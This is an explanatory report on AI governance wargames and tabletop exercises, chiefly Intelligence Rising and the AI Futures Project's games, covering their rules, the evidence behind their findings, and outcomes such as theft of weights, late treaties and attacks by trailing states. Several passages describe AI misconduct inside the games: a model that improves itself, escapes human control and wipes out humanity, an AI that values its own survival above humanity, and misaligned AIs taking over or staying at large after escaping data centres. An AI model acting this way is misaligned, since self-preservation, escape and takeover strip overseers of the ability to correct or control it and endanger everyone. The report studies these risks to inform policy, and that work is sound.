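# Tabletop exercises and wargames as tests of AI governance goals

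## What is a scenario exercise, and how could it test a policy goal?

In a scenario exercise, people play presidents, ministers, company heads or other decision-makers and decide what to do in an imagined future. Armed forces have used these exercises for training and planning for two centuries. Since 2017, researchers, think tanks and governments have run exercises about artificial intelligence (AI). Many are set in the years when AI comes to match people at most intellectual work, a level researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). Organisers and players have used the exercises to recommend policies, such as guarding AI models against theft or agreeing with rivals to slow AI development. How reliable that advice is depends on how the exercises work.

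Intelligence Rising is one of the longest-running scenario exercises on AI. In August 2025, the reporter Billy Perrigo described one session in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers met in Paris and split into teams. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the United States team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the world's most advanced chip factories. By 2027, a run of research successes had put human-level AI within reach, and no team had spent anything that turn on making it safe. The moderator warned that a catastrophe was only a matter of time if they continued this way, but the teams kept racing. One team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe, and the model began to improve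 itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity.

We can't tell from one playthrough whether the players would have survived if one team had funded safety research, or if the Americans had kept selling chips. The moderator evidently thought that cooperation would have given them a chance, but the moderator's views and the game's rules strongly influenced what followed from each choice.

### Terms and sizes

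Exercise is the general word for any event of this kind, and a run is one complete playing. The facilitator (called the moderator in Paris) leads the run and usually also handles adjudication, which means deciding what the players' actions bring about. Adjudication can rest on judgement, dice or fixed rules. An inject is a piece of news, such as a report that someone has stolen an AI model, that the organisers introduce during a run to see how the players respond. Afterwards, the organisers may write an after-action report on what the players did and concluded.

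"Wargame" is harder to define. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition, and uses "wargame" to mean a model of warfare in which events affect the players' decisions and those decisions affect events. NATO lists player decisions, friction and feedback as the key elements. *Wargaming for International Relations research*, by the political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), does not limit wargames to warfare. Its definition, which Rachel Tecott of the US Naval War College quotes in a review, requires human players, a scenario, rules, and outcomes with consequences that motivate the players. In all three accounts, players face the consequences of their choices. A wargame, then, is an exercise, military or not, in which opposed players' choices change what happens next.

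A tabletop exercise is a discussion around a table, with light rules, that lasts hours rather than days. A tabletop exercise can also be a wargame, as Intelligence Rising is, because its rival teams get in each other's way. In the "Day After AGI" exercises run by RAND, an American research institute, all the players are on the same side. They act as members of a committee advising the US President and produce a recommendation, with no opposing team to respond to it.

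Games also differ in size, and *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. In a decision game, the facilitator gives the players a prompt, asks what they would do, and then asks why. It takes an hour or two, works about as well online, and needs little or no adjudication, because the players discuss their answers but the answers don't change the story. A tabletop exercise takes longer to prepare and play, but one person can often run and adjudicate it alone. A full wargame takes months or even a year to plan and several days, sometimes more than a week, to play. It needs a staff of adjudicators, facilitators and note-takers.

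Larger games yield finer detail but are harder to repeat, which matters a good deal for testing. The UK Ministry of Defence, citing American experience, advises that most wargames should be small, cheap and frequent.

### Origins

Modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules for playing out tactical manoeuvres, and the chief of the general staff introduced their game into the army. During the Cold War, RAND applied wargaming to nuclear policy, with players acting as governments in a crisis. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, pioneered the written scenario, an account of a future that planners prepare for because it is plausible, even if it is unlikely. The oil company Shell later made scenarios famous in business through its handling of the 1973 oil crisis. The AI exercises draw on both traditions. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael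 Page, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tried out the first version of an AI strategy role-play, which grew into Intelligence Rising. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) traces the game to a review of methods for studying the future that had identified role-play as important.

### Four purposes

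In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, co-director of RAND's Center for Gaming, sorted policy games into four kinds by what they are meant to produce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her scheme.

Some games explore a system by drawing out how experts think the parts of a problem are connected and how it might develop. Most early AI role-plays were of this kind. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In the unstructured version, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. The resulting stories ranged from espionage and the chip supply to religion and social robots, often with five or more topics in a single game. This format is a good way to find connections between topics but, as the paper acknowledges, a poor way to find patterns that recur across games, because no two runs had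 much in common.

In other games, the organisers compare conditions by changing something about the situation and watching whether people decide differently. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME about a process of this kind that began in 2022 and met in the White House Situation Room. Officials from several departments tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves in an AI race. They pitted the two sides against each other under varying circumstances to see how the course of the race would change. The details are classified, so outsiders can't learn from the comparison, but of the four purposes, comparing conditions comes closest to testing a policy.

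Players can also come up with options that nobody had considered. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, in which rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, collects the playbooks and capabilities that players discussed. Those players had limited room to invent, though, because a simulated staff gave them courses of action at the start. Bartels doubts that a single session produces much. In the famous cases, such as the US Naval War College between the world wars, new ideas came from many games over several years, and researchers changed the set-up, roles and rules between games.

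The last purpose is to evaluate what players do against some standard. AI exercises seldom do this formally. At the end of the early role-plays, players assessed how well their role had met its own goals, and the Paris moderator made a similar judgment when he scolded the teams for neglecting safety. Judging the players differs from judging a policy goal, because a team can pursue a goal skillfully and still find that it made no difference.

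### Trajectories

Whether a goal makes a difference depends on the world in which people pursue it. A trajectory is one course AI could take, and trajectories differ mainly in four features.

Scenarios differ in how soon very capable AI arrives. *AI 2027*, a forecast that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, depicts superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a "Plateau" scenario, in which technical limits keep AI to useful but narrow work. An inspection system that takes a decade to negotiate might work well in the Plateau scenario but never come into being in the *AI 2027* one.

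How fast AI advances in the final stage is a separate question from when it arrives, because it could arrive late and then advance very fast. The faster it advances, the fewer chances a government has to notice and correct a mistake. In *AI 2027*, the final stage takes months because AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes a tabletop exercise set at that pace, in which each half-hour round covered a few months and the AI grew more capable each round.

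Nobody knows how hard alignment (making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend) will be, and the exercise that Adler joined left this partly to chance. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll set its values. The roll produced a misaligned AI that would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. With a luckier roll, the same decisions by the human players might have led to a quite different outcome.

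The number of leading actors also matters. *AI 2027* describes one American company, "OpenBrain", with rivals three to nine months behind. A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind. A company with a nine-month lead can stop for six months and stay ahead, but with a one-month lead it would be overtaken before it finished its first safety review, unless the others stopped as well. An organiser who played only the first scenario could easily conclude that one company can slow down alone and keep its lead.

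### What a test would need

Wargames have tested plans before. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook recounts how Major General J. M. Grierson spent five months in 1905 playing out a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the British force across the Channel in seven days, using 42 vessels. In the game, only 22 transports were in operation by the tenth day and the crossing took 34 days, by which time Germany had won. Planners then reworked the mobilisation. Grierson ran the game only once, but the result depended on the supply of ships, which officers could check by counting them.

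Exercises about AGI have nothing so easy to count, so their design matters more. Suppose organisers want to know whether securing model weights improves the ending. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so whoever copies them has the model.) They would need to play that goal in several trajectories, for the reasons just given, and also do runs without it. If the players secure the weights and the world survives, the security may have saved it, or the AI may have been harmless from the start. Organisers can tell which only by comparing similar runs with poor security. Since players vary, each version needs more than one run. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that a single run invites false lessons, because it can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable.

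Something other than the players' opinions has to decide the results. Players may want secure weights and recommend them, and they may get them by spending money and turns on security, but neither shows that security improved the ending. Reports on exercises can move from one of these claims to the next without acknowledging it. Letting the facilitator decide does not solve the problem. Avin and colleagues write that in the unstructured role-plays, the outcome of an action depended heavily on the facilitator's own picture of the world. A facilitator who thinks theft is the main danger will tend to reward the team that prevents it.

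Fixed rules help only to a degree, because they rest on assumptions too. TIME observes that the rules of Intelligence Rising assume powerful and probably dangerous AI will arrive within a few years. But if organisers write the rules down beforehand, the same assumptions apply to the runs with the goal and the runs without it, and an outsider can read them and object.

Finally, a test needs a record of every run, including the dull ones. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, argues that wargames are valuable for explaining how and why an outcome came about, and that analysts should look for patterns across many games. Public records of the AI exercises are less complete. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in another of RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports, give a single summary of six runs of one scenario. The published findings on 43 games of Intelligence Rising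 are based on the recollections and judgements of three senior facilitators questioned by an expert.

Even an exercise that met all these conditions would support only the claim that, if the rules are roughly right, the goal helps. Games produce data about people deciding in artificial settings and cannot validate anything without other analysis, as Bartels wrote in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016). The US Navy had such analysis between the wars, when it tested air attacks and supply with real ships and aircraft and used the results to correct the rules of its games. Nobody can run comparable trials with superhuman AIs to check the rules of an AI exercise.

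There is better evidence that role-play captures how people decide. Avin and colleagues cite experiments in which both experts and novices were bad at forecasting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups who took on the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had done. These results are a reason to take players' choices under pressure seriously, but they are not evidence about how the technology would respond, which often determines how an AI exercise ends.

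Most organisers had other aims. Lawfare lists teaching, exploration and analysis as the main uses of wargaming, and the AI exercises focus mainly on teaching and rehearsal. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, but also useful for exploring plausible futures. RAND has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* page also lists testing strategies among their uses. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris run, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong".

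An exercise meant for teaching can reasonably speed up events that a test would have to leave open. Avin and colleagues assumed rapid AI progress partly to make the game more dramatic, and they sensibly tell players about this bias in every debrief. Bartels warns that open role-plays may strongly reinforce wrong lessons, and she recommends follow-up sessions to correct them.

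## What happened to policy goals in 43 games of Intelligence Rising?

Between September 2020 and July 2024, players in 43 games of Intelligence Rising pursued many of the goals that people now propose for governing advanced AI, including treaties, pauses, nationalisation and joint safety research. The three facilitators who led those games later described how these efforts usually turned out. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call this the first study to report findings from games about AI's future. It appeared as a preprint (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) and a few months later in the journal *Futures*.

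### How the game works

In September 2019, Avin and a wider group of collaborators met for five days at the Future of Humanity Institute and turned the free-form role-play into the first structured version. They revised it in February 2020 and moved it online that spring because of the pandemic. In-person games resumed in 2022, but players still used laptops and phones to see the game's materials. That year a new charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took over the project. The core rules barely changed over the 43 games.

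Four teams play, usually with two or three people each: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). The designers had tried other roles in the free-form games, but found that actors who neither built advanced AI nor governed its builders had little effect on the outcome.

Each team has four scores, described in the players' briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. Soft power lets a team shape opinion, attract researchers and pass laws. Hard power is military force. Teams use cyber power to hack each other and defend themselves, and their budget to hire people and raise the other scores.

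Teams also have AI talent, a number that stands for researchers, data and computing power. Every turn they must assign all of it to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The tree has two branches, one for language and models of the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex settings. Completing a basic technology unlocks products and capabilities that build on it. For example, a general language model gives a team an extra point of talent and makes automated propaganda possible, which is worth a point of soft power. New AI products can also raise "concerns", harmful side effects that players can spend effort to reduce.

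The fourth and highest level of the tree holds radically transformative AI, the game's name for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. One form is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals on its own. The other is "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that together can do much the same work.

Each turn covers two years, according to the *Intelligence Rising* project page of CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin works. The teams negotiate first, and then each commits to its research and two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen. Players can make up any policy action they like, and a team can keep its research and one of its two actions secret. The designers capped the actions at two to make attention scarce, so a government that uses one on an election and the other on Taiwan has none left for AI safety that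 turn.

The facilitator resolves all the actions at once by rolling six-sided dice, with a five or six counting as a success, and then tells the players what has happened in the world. Only the team concerned hears the results of a secret action. The facilitator also keeps a global stability score, which starts at seven out of ten. A US election takes place every second turn, and the facilitator decides it with a dice roll that accounts for the economy, civil unrest and foreign interference.

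A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if it leads every other team by three points on one of its scores for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

Two checks decide many of the endings. If the teams have signed a treaty on AI, the facilitator may ask each of them in secret whether it will comply or try to defect. Defecting is harder if the players have put a lot of work into verification. When a team deploys radically transformative AI, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe. Each deploying team rolls separately, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone, so the risk rises with the number of deployers. If each system had an independent 80% chance of being safe (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic), the chance that every system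 was safe would be 80% with one deployment, 64% with two and 51% with three.

### A turn, invented for illustration

The turn below, including its scores and dice rolls, is fictional. It is the second turn of a game, global stability is at six, and the teams have committed to the following.

| Team | Public action | Second action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Founds a safety institute with Alphabet | Spends on jobs in swing states before the election (public) | Safety |
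| Alphabet | Joins the institute | Poaches researchers from Tencent (secret) | Mostly the next language model, a little safety |
| Chinese government | Subsidises chip factories | Hacks Alphabet to copy its research (secret) | Safety |
| Tencent | Recruits through its video games | Lends its cyber power to the hack (secret) | The next language model |

The facilitator lets the institute go ahead without a roll because both founders want it. For the hack, the facilitator gives China three dice, plus a fourth for Tencent's help, and rules that one success is enough. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, so four dice give at least one success about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for three. One of the dice shows a six, so China gets a copy of Alphabet's work, and Alphabet doesn't find out.

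Alphabet's own research also succeeds. Its new language model can do routine office work, which adds to the company's budget but raises a concern about unemployment. No team has saved an action to address it, so global stability drops to five. In the election that follows, the facilitator decides the governing party needs a roll of four or higher to stay in office because of the lost jobs. The roll is a two, so from the next turn the American players must act as a president from the other party, who may have no interest in the safety institute.

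Everybody at the table now knows about the institute and the new model. Alphabet thinks it is a turn ahead of its rivals and will plan its next turn on that basis.

### The evidence for the findings

Avin facilitated 20 of the 43 games, Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, sometimes together, totaling almost 200 hours of play. The team encouraged them to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes by prominence, such as espionage or agreements between states. They filled it in for 17 games (40%). For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report to the client.

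The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, led the work of drawing out the lessons. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games. Each facilitator then separately listed answers to three questions: what decision-makers need to know about AI in the next ten years, which storylines and behaviours kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. In a joint session they put the answers on virtual sticky notes, sorted them into clusters and discussed what each cluster meant.

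The three wrote their lists separately, which kept one person's memory from influencing the others'. But they had swapped experiences for years, and they acknowledge that their reflections are not independent. They had also helped to design the game. Their summary gives most frequencies in words such as "often" or "in quite a few games", and the study doesn't count how many treaties the players signed or how many games ended well. Statements that something never happened are probably the most reliable, since a facilitator would likely remember an exception.

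Five of the games, with 20 to 60 players each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. The groups included university and training courses, student groups, think tanks, two insurance companies and, in four games, AI companies. No games are listed under governments, but three are listed under "other", and the charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, names government AI policy teams among its clients in its *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). At least 39 of the 43 games included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

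In the text of the journal version, the 38 games for existing groups consist of 22 paid and 17 unpaid ones, which makes 39. The correct split is 21 paid and 17 unpaid. The appendix, which lists every game, shows that clients paid for 22 of all 43 games, but one of those was a conference game in March 2023, not a game for an existing group. The error doesn't affect the findings.

### Regulation came late

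In most games, governments fell behind well before anyone came close to radically transformative AI. Companies released products that raised concerns, and governments spent their two actions on those concerns while the companies were already building the next products. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were automating jobs on a large scale or pursuing radically transformative AI. Government policies were seldom inventive enough to stay relevant for long. An early start did not always help, because governments that had acted strongly on AI safety sometimes turned to other goals in later turns.

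Global stability nearly always fell as a result. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of a drop from seven to two or three by turn four, about eight years into the story, mainly because of unaddressed concerns or hostile moves between the United States and China. They offer these figures as an illustration and don't call them an average. Still, a world at two or three can't take much more trouble before everyone loses, and teams often reached the most advanced AI only on the final turn.

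American elections made it harder to keep to a policy. Before an election, the US team sometimes used its actions only to improve its party's chances. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, other states could no longer count on earlier agreements, and these games tended to end badly. Gruetzemacher told the news site Axios in March 2025 (*Seeing the future of AI*) that race conditions are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States".

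The damage from a change of president depended on how the players portrayed the new one. The facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching quickly from playing one party's president to playing the other's. Most players came from Europe and North America and from groups interested in AI risk, so this result partly reflects what such people expect from a Republican president.

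### Safety research had advocates, but the money went elsewhere

In almost every game, at least one team advocated for AI safety, sometimes starting only halfway through. Companies in particular spent much of their time persuading both their own government and the rival one that AI was dangerous and that safety mattered, but their own research went mostly into making AI more capable. As they approached radically transformative AI, they hurriedly assigned talent to the safety technologies they had skipped and urged other teams to contribute.

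Some teams did share safety research. Companies coordinated their projects, or a company and a government founded a joint organisation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that such arrangements are worth having even if some members use the others' work without contributing. This makes sense in the game because one unsafe system is a disaster for everyone, so a team that funds a rival's safety research also protects itself.

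But they doubt that anyone can organise the sharing at the last moment. Teams may reach the end of the game with very different amounts of safety knowledge. Some safety research stays secret because publishing it would reveal how the underlying AI works, and a team that has published research may lack the time or skill to adapt it to its own system. Players acting as the Chinese government tended to invest in safety early and were at least as careful as the US team. The companies were usually the least careful, especially near the end.

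The facilitators report that an advocate for safety often helped steer a game towards a better ending, but never guaranteed one. They also note that the advocate may have been expressing a player's own convictions or cynically collecting soft power.

The games give almost no evidence on whether audits of AI companies work, because players rarely made them a priority. American companies deceived their government much more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty to stop advancing AI until all the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take this deception as a reason for research and policy on rigorous audits.

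### Nationalisation was easier for China

Governments often tried to take control of their AI companies, usually late in the game. This changed little in China, because the government and company teams tended to sit together and plan their turns jointly from early on, although nobody had told them to and the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. A formal takeover gave the Chinese state more power with few drawbacks. In one example, China nationalises Baidu and gains a decisive advantage in cyber power.

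An American takeover was harder, because the facilitators required extra dice rolls for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge by the company. US teams mostly settled for a public-private partnership. The company typically kept the final say over whether to deploy radically transformative AI, while the government stood ready to defend it by force. US teams very rarely invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private firms' work for national defence. By that stage the companies had enough money and influence to avoid it.

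Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially together with international agreements, solved the coordination problem better than anything else and gave the best chance of winning. Few games got that far, and in some that did, deception still wrecked the agreement at the end. The facilitators also ruled somewhat differently on what an attempted takeover achieved.

Nationalisation ended the race between a government and its own companies, but direct races between states, which occurred in a large minority of games, often began with it. The study cautiously recommends that governments examine nationalisation early and prepare the legal options, with safeguards, so that they don't have to improvise if they ever want to use it.

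### Stolen models and blockaded chips

Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events in the games. In the early turns, governments and companies used cyber power to spy on rivals' research or sabotage it, and states sometimes bribed a rival company's employees instead. Later, cyber power often decided the game. It was surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in AI and the other in cyber power, and the second would then steal what the first had built. Players who had neglected their defences discovered in the last turn that their opponents also had what they had spent years developing.

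Companies and governments could use an action to pool their cyber power against an expected attack, but even if this made them as strong as the attacker, the result still depended on dice. A theft in the last turn was especially damaging because it could let both blocs deploy at once, each with its own safety roll, or set off a wave of attacks.

The facilitators regard a failure to secure AI systems as one of the most likely triggers of a full-scale war late in an AI race. The games are good evidence that security failures are destabilizing, since thefts were frequent and disrupted how games ended. They are much weaker evidence of how much better security would have helped, because the study doesn't compare games where a team guarded its models well with games where it didn't. Even with good security, a company that keeps its lead may still deploy something unsafe.

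Interference with the chip supply slowed AI development but didn't stop it. In around a third of the most recent games, chips were the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and seized the chip factories there. Western AI companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. China sometimes gained if it managed to restart production. Chips mattered so much to players that the designers added a separate rule for computing power after a participant asked for one.

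In the games, a slowdown of this kind came with mistrust and a fall in global stability, even when the fighting didn't spread. Those are poor conditions for negotiating the treaty needed to make use of the extra time for safety research. The facilitators found that military conflict never improved an ending. Data centres and safety research were destroyed, teams lost talented researchers, and everybody had a reason to deploy in a hurry.

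### Treaties were rare, and no team held back a finished system

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop radically transformative AI jointly. Many races led to talks, but these started close to the end, and under time pressure the two governments usually failed to agree on terms. When there was a treaty and the facilitator ran the secret check, at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually defected. Cyberattacks or armed conflict often followed in the closing minutes.

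Cooperating earlier seems to have helped. Avin and colleagues noticed in the first structured games that agreements came more easily if cooperation began early and kept expanding, if the players were already inclined to cooperate, or if a common threat appeared, such as a major accident. They thought a good outcome often required cooperation on safety. After 43 more games, the facilitators thought the best chances of a good outcome came from recognising the size of the problem early, building trust over years and then signing a treaty with rigorous verification of both states and companies. The rules partly guarantee this result, because the facilitator makes defection harder for players who have worked on verification.

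Even if the teams had made a treaty to wait until they were highly confident that the AI was safe, and everyone had kept it, the facilitator typically rolled a die to decide how the story ended. The roll represents doubts about whether anyone can solve the technical problem and whether global governance would hold up.

The facilitators say that pausing AI development before AGI or comprehensive AI services frequently led to better outcomes and often prevented a catastrophe, because it left time to check that the AI was safe. This seems to contradict another of their findings, that no team in any game delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all the games.

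The difference was in the timing. Some players agreed to stop while the most advanced AI was still out of reach, when they gave up little by stopping and others were stopping too. Once a team had the system, it stood to win the game, and often a rival was about to deploy. Every team in that position went ahead, even teams with players who had spent hours talking about safety and knew the subject from their work.

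This is the clearest result of the 43 games, and it matters for any policy that relies on a company to hold back a dangerous system at the last step. It is less clear how far this applies outside the game. A player who waits on the last turn gives up a win and spoils the ending, while a real company that went ahead would risk lives, possibly including those of its own staff. The facilitators call the early pauses "perhaps less realistic". It is hard to judge how much the pauses themselves contributed, because the facilitators don't say how many games included one, and players who can agree on a pause may be unusually cooperative in other ways.

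### Assurances for the side that is losing

Quite a few games ended with an attack by whoever was in second place. The attacker was usually a bloc made up of a government and its company, which acted when it learned that the other bloc was about to deploy radically transformative AI. Some attacks were cyber operations and others were military, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators frequently saw the leading team's strong safety efforts come to nothing because a state that was behind started a conflict.

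Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain the attacks by the decisive advantage over all other states that radically transformative AI would give, or would appear to give, the first state to have it. That state's AI would also spread its values, whether Chinese or Western. A state that expects to live under its rival's system indefinitely may see the deployment as a threat to its existence, even if the AI is perfectly safe, and may decide that war is the smaller risk.

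The facilitators conclude that states need assurance beforehand that they will keep their autonomy and values whoever wins the AI race. They say such agreements are often necessary for the best outcomes, especially when a single AI system is likely to dominate. The assurance would have to cover both democratic and non-democratic governments, so each side would have to accept that a form of government it opposes will continue indefinitely. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, say they have grown more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They consider that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

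Such a promise is hard to make believable. China might agree, for example, to let Western states build their own advanced AI if China builds it first, but once China has the system, nobody may be strong enough to enforce the agreement. The facilitators think that technical safeguards inside the AI would have to bind the winner, and that the other side would have to monitor development closely enough to confirm that the safeguards were there. Rival states would have to cooperate on their most sensitive security technology to a degree that the facilitators call unprecedented.

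The parties would also need to agree on what autonomy means. A winner might forbid others from building advanced AI but let them use its own, and Western users of a Chinese system might then have to accept its censorship. Some governments also have territorial aims that conflict with the sovereignty of others, such as Russia in Ukraine and China over Taiwan. A general promise to respect everyone's autonomy would immediately raise those disputes.

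There is good evidence that the attacks recurred in the games, and fear of a rival's lasting dominance is a plausible motive for them. The evidence for the remedy is weaker, because the study doesn't describe any game in which states exchanged such assurances and the runner-up then held back. The facilitators present the remedy as something they have come to believe, and add that researchers have given this type of agreement too little attention.

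### Results that have not appeared

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, drawing on recent research about policies for governing the most advanced AI. This version might have shown more directly which policies players choose and what happens as a result. The study excludes every game that used it, to keep the 43 games comparable, and the team does not appear to have published results from it elsewhere. The charity has also been developing other games, including Science 2030, which covers the next five years of AI in scientific research and was on the programme of *Decision-Making at the Edge*, a 2026 session at SXSW London.

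There also seems to be no published study of how the game affects its players. The organisers have surveyed participants before and after playing, and in 2024 they were preparing a paper on whether the game changes people's attitudes, knowledge and behaviour. Technology Strategy Roleplay acknowledged in its annual report that it had not yet published what it had learned from evaluations going back to 2019. By then it had run about 50 games, with about 150 players in the latest 18 months, assuming eight players per game.

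In the meantime, the facilitators have reported their impressions that players often arrived fairly sure of how AI would develop, and left with more respect for the uncertainty and for how easily other people's plans can defeat good intentions. Talking about radical change became normal during a game, even among professionals who would have found the subject too speculative at work. Players focused on privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in early turns, especially in games played before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and on catastrophe in later turns. These impressions come from conversations during a game or just after it, so they can't show whether anyone went on to make different decisions.

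## What did the tabletop games of the AI 2027 authors show?

Players of Intelligence Rising usually get several two-year turns before anyone can build the most advanced AI. The AI Futures Project's games start when AI is a few months from taking over AI research. Most end after about a year of game time with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

The games developed alongside a written forecast. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the project, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents take over its programming and then its research. A Chinese competitor follows close behind with the help of stolen model weights. When OpenBrain is no longer sure that its newest AI shares its aims, it can race on or slow down. The authors wrote an ending for each choice, one with human extinction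 and the other with a permanent concentration of power. They meant the story as a prediction, not as advice. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the story's speed by April 2026.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop games and on comments from more than 100 people. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, then threw the draft away and wrote it again. The count on the *About Us* page of their AI Futures Project website doesn't quite match, with "more than a dozen" games informing the story and over 30 in total.

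A game that turns out like *AI 2027* is not separate evidence that the real world would, because the games and the story influenced each other. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo said that the standard game usually turns out like *AI 2027*. He added that this is no coincidence, because the authors ran some of the games as research for the story. Later games then took their opening from the story.

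### How a game works

The standard game takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have taken part, as have congressional staffers and journalists. In the run where Adler played the AI, two people played the US President and his chief of staff, and one person represented the whole AI safety community. In other runs, people have played the leading AI companies, China and Europe.

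Kokotajlo asks players to do what they think their actor would realistically do, while teams in Intelligence Rising compete to win. The results of Kokotajlo's games therefore probably depend more on what the players believe about presidents and company heads, and less on what the rules reward.

The story in the original version opens in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights and is running its own copy. The authors chose this moment because it was the last one they felt able to predict with any confidence. They thought no major government would intervene earlier, and no company would have good enough security to keep China out. Later versions start in 2028, 2029 or 2030, but AI is still only a few months from automating research. Because the theft happens before the first turn, the original version can't show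 whether better security would have prevented it, or what difference that would have made.

A game gets through six or seven half-hour rounds, or about a year of the story.

Each game also needs a way to set the AI's goals. In Adler's run, dice determined them. In another game, the AI player drew them from a range that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Sometimes the AI player decides. The choice matters because by the end of the standard game, the humans have usually given the AIs so much power that human safety depends entirely on the AIs' goals.

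The results depend on the facilitator's judgement. In the comments on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, an essay by a game designer, someone who had played one of the project's games for more than six hours wished for a simulation that responded accurately to creative strategies. The game master had time only for quick, improvised rulings. Another commenter asked to see the rules, which the project does not appear to have published, although groups can apply through its website to run the game. Contrary Research has described the rules of its own game, which is set in a world inspired by *AI 2027* and has five teams, no dice and an AI as game master. Those rules don't show how Kokotajlo's facilitators reach their decisions.

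### What usually happened

By the end of July 2026, the project had run about 100 games. Around 90 used the standard opening or a later-dated version of it. In the other ten or so, the organisers told the players at the start that the United States and China had informally agreed to slow AI down. The project doesn't seem to have published a count of the outcomes. The nearest thing to one is Kokotajlo's recollection in the interview with 80,000 Hours.

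In the standard game, the United States races China and the American companies race one another, while the President and the company heads struggle over who controls the technology. Other countries realise late that they are about to lose power. The public is very angry but usually achieves little. Each player fears losing to a rival, so the players encourage the AIs to improve themselves and put them in charge of more and more. By the last turn, superintelligent AIs are rapidly transforming the world, and if they are misaligned, they can easily take it over.

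The AI Futures Project reported that all of its first 30 or so games included cyberattacks. Some included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalated to a third world war. In some games the governments did so little that the leading company ended up with the power.

Kokotajlo says that humanity sometimes survived because the AI player decided that the AIs were aligned. In other games, the AI player decided that the AIs would be misaligned unless people acted to prevent it, and those games often ended in an AI takeover. Even when the AIs were aligned, the players had to settle who would command them.

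### Shutdowns that came too late

In some games, though not most, governments reversed course completely after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre. The American and Chinese leaders would agree to unplug their data centres until they understood what was going on, but by then it was usually too late to stop the AI. Such agreements happened often enough that Kokotajlo cites them against people who think they are politically impossible.

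These reversals are reasonable evidence that people playing leaders will consider extreme measures after a visible disaster. Real leaders might hesitate longer, since a player who unplugs a data centre doesn't lose money or face voters.

Three or four games stopped in almost the same position. Most of the world's data centres were off, and an international consortium was working out how to rebuild AI slowly and openly. The United States, China or both were secretly continuing AI work on a small stock of smuggled chips. An escaped AI, which had frightened the governments into the agreement, was still at large.

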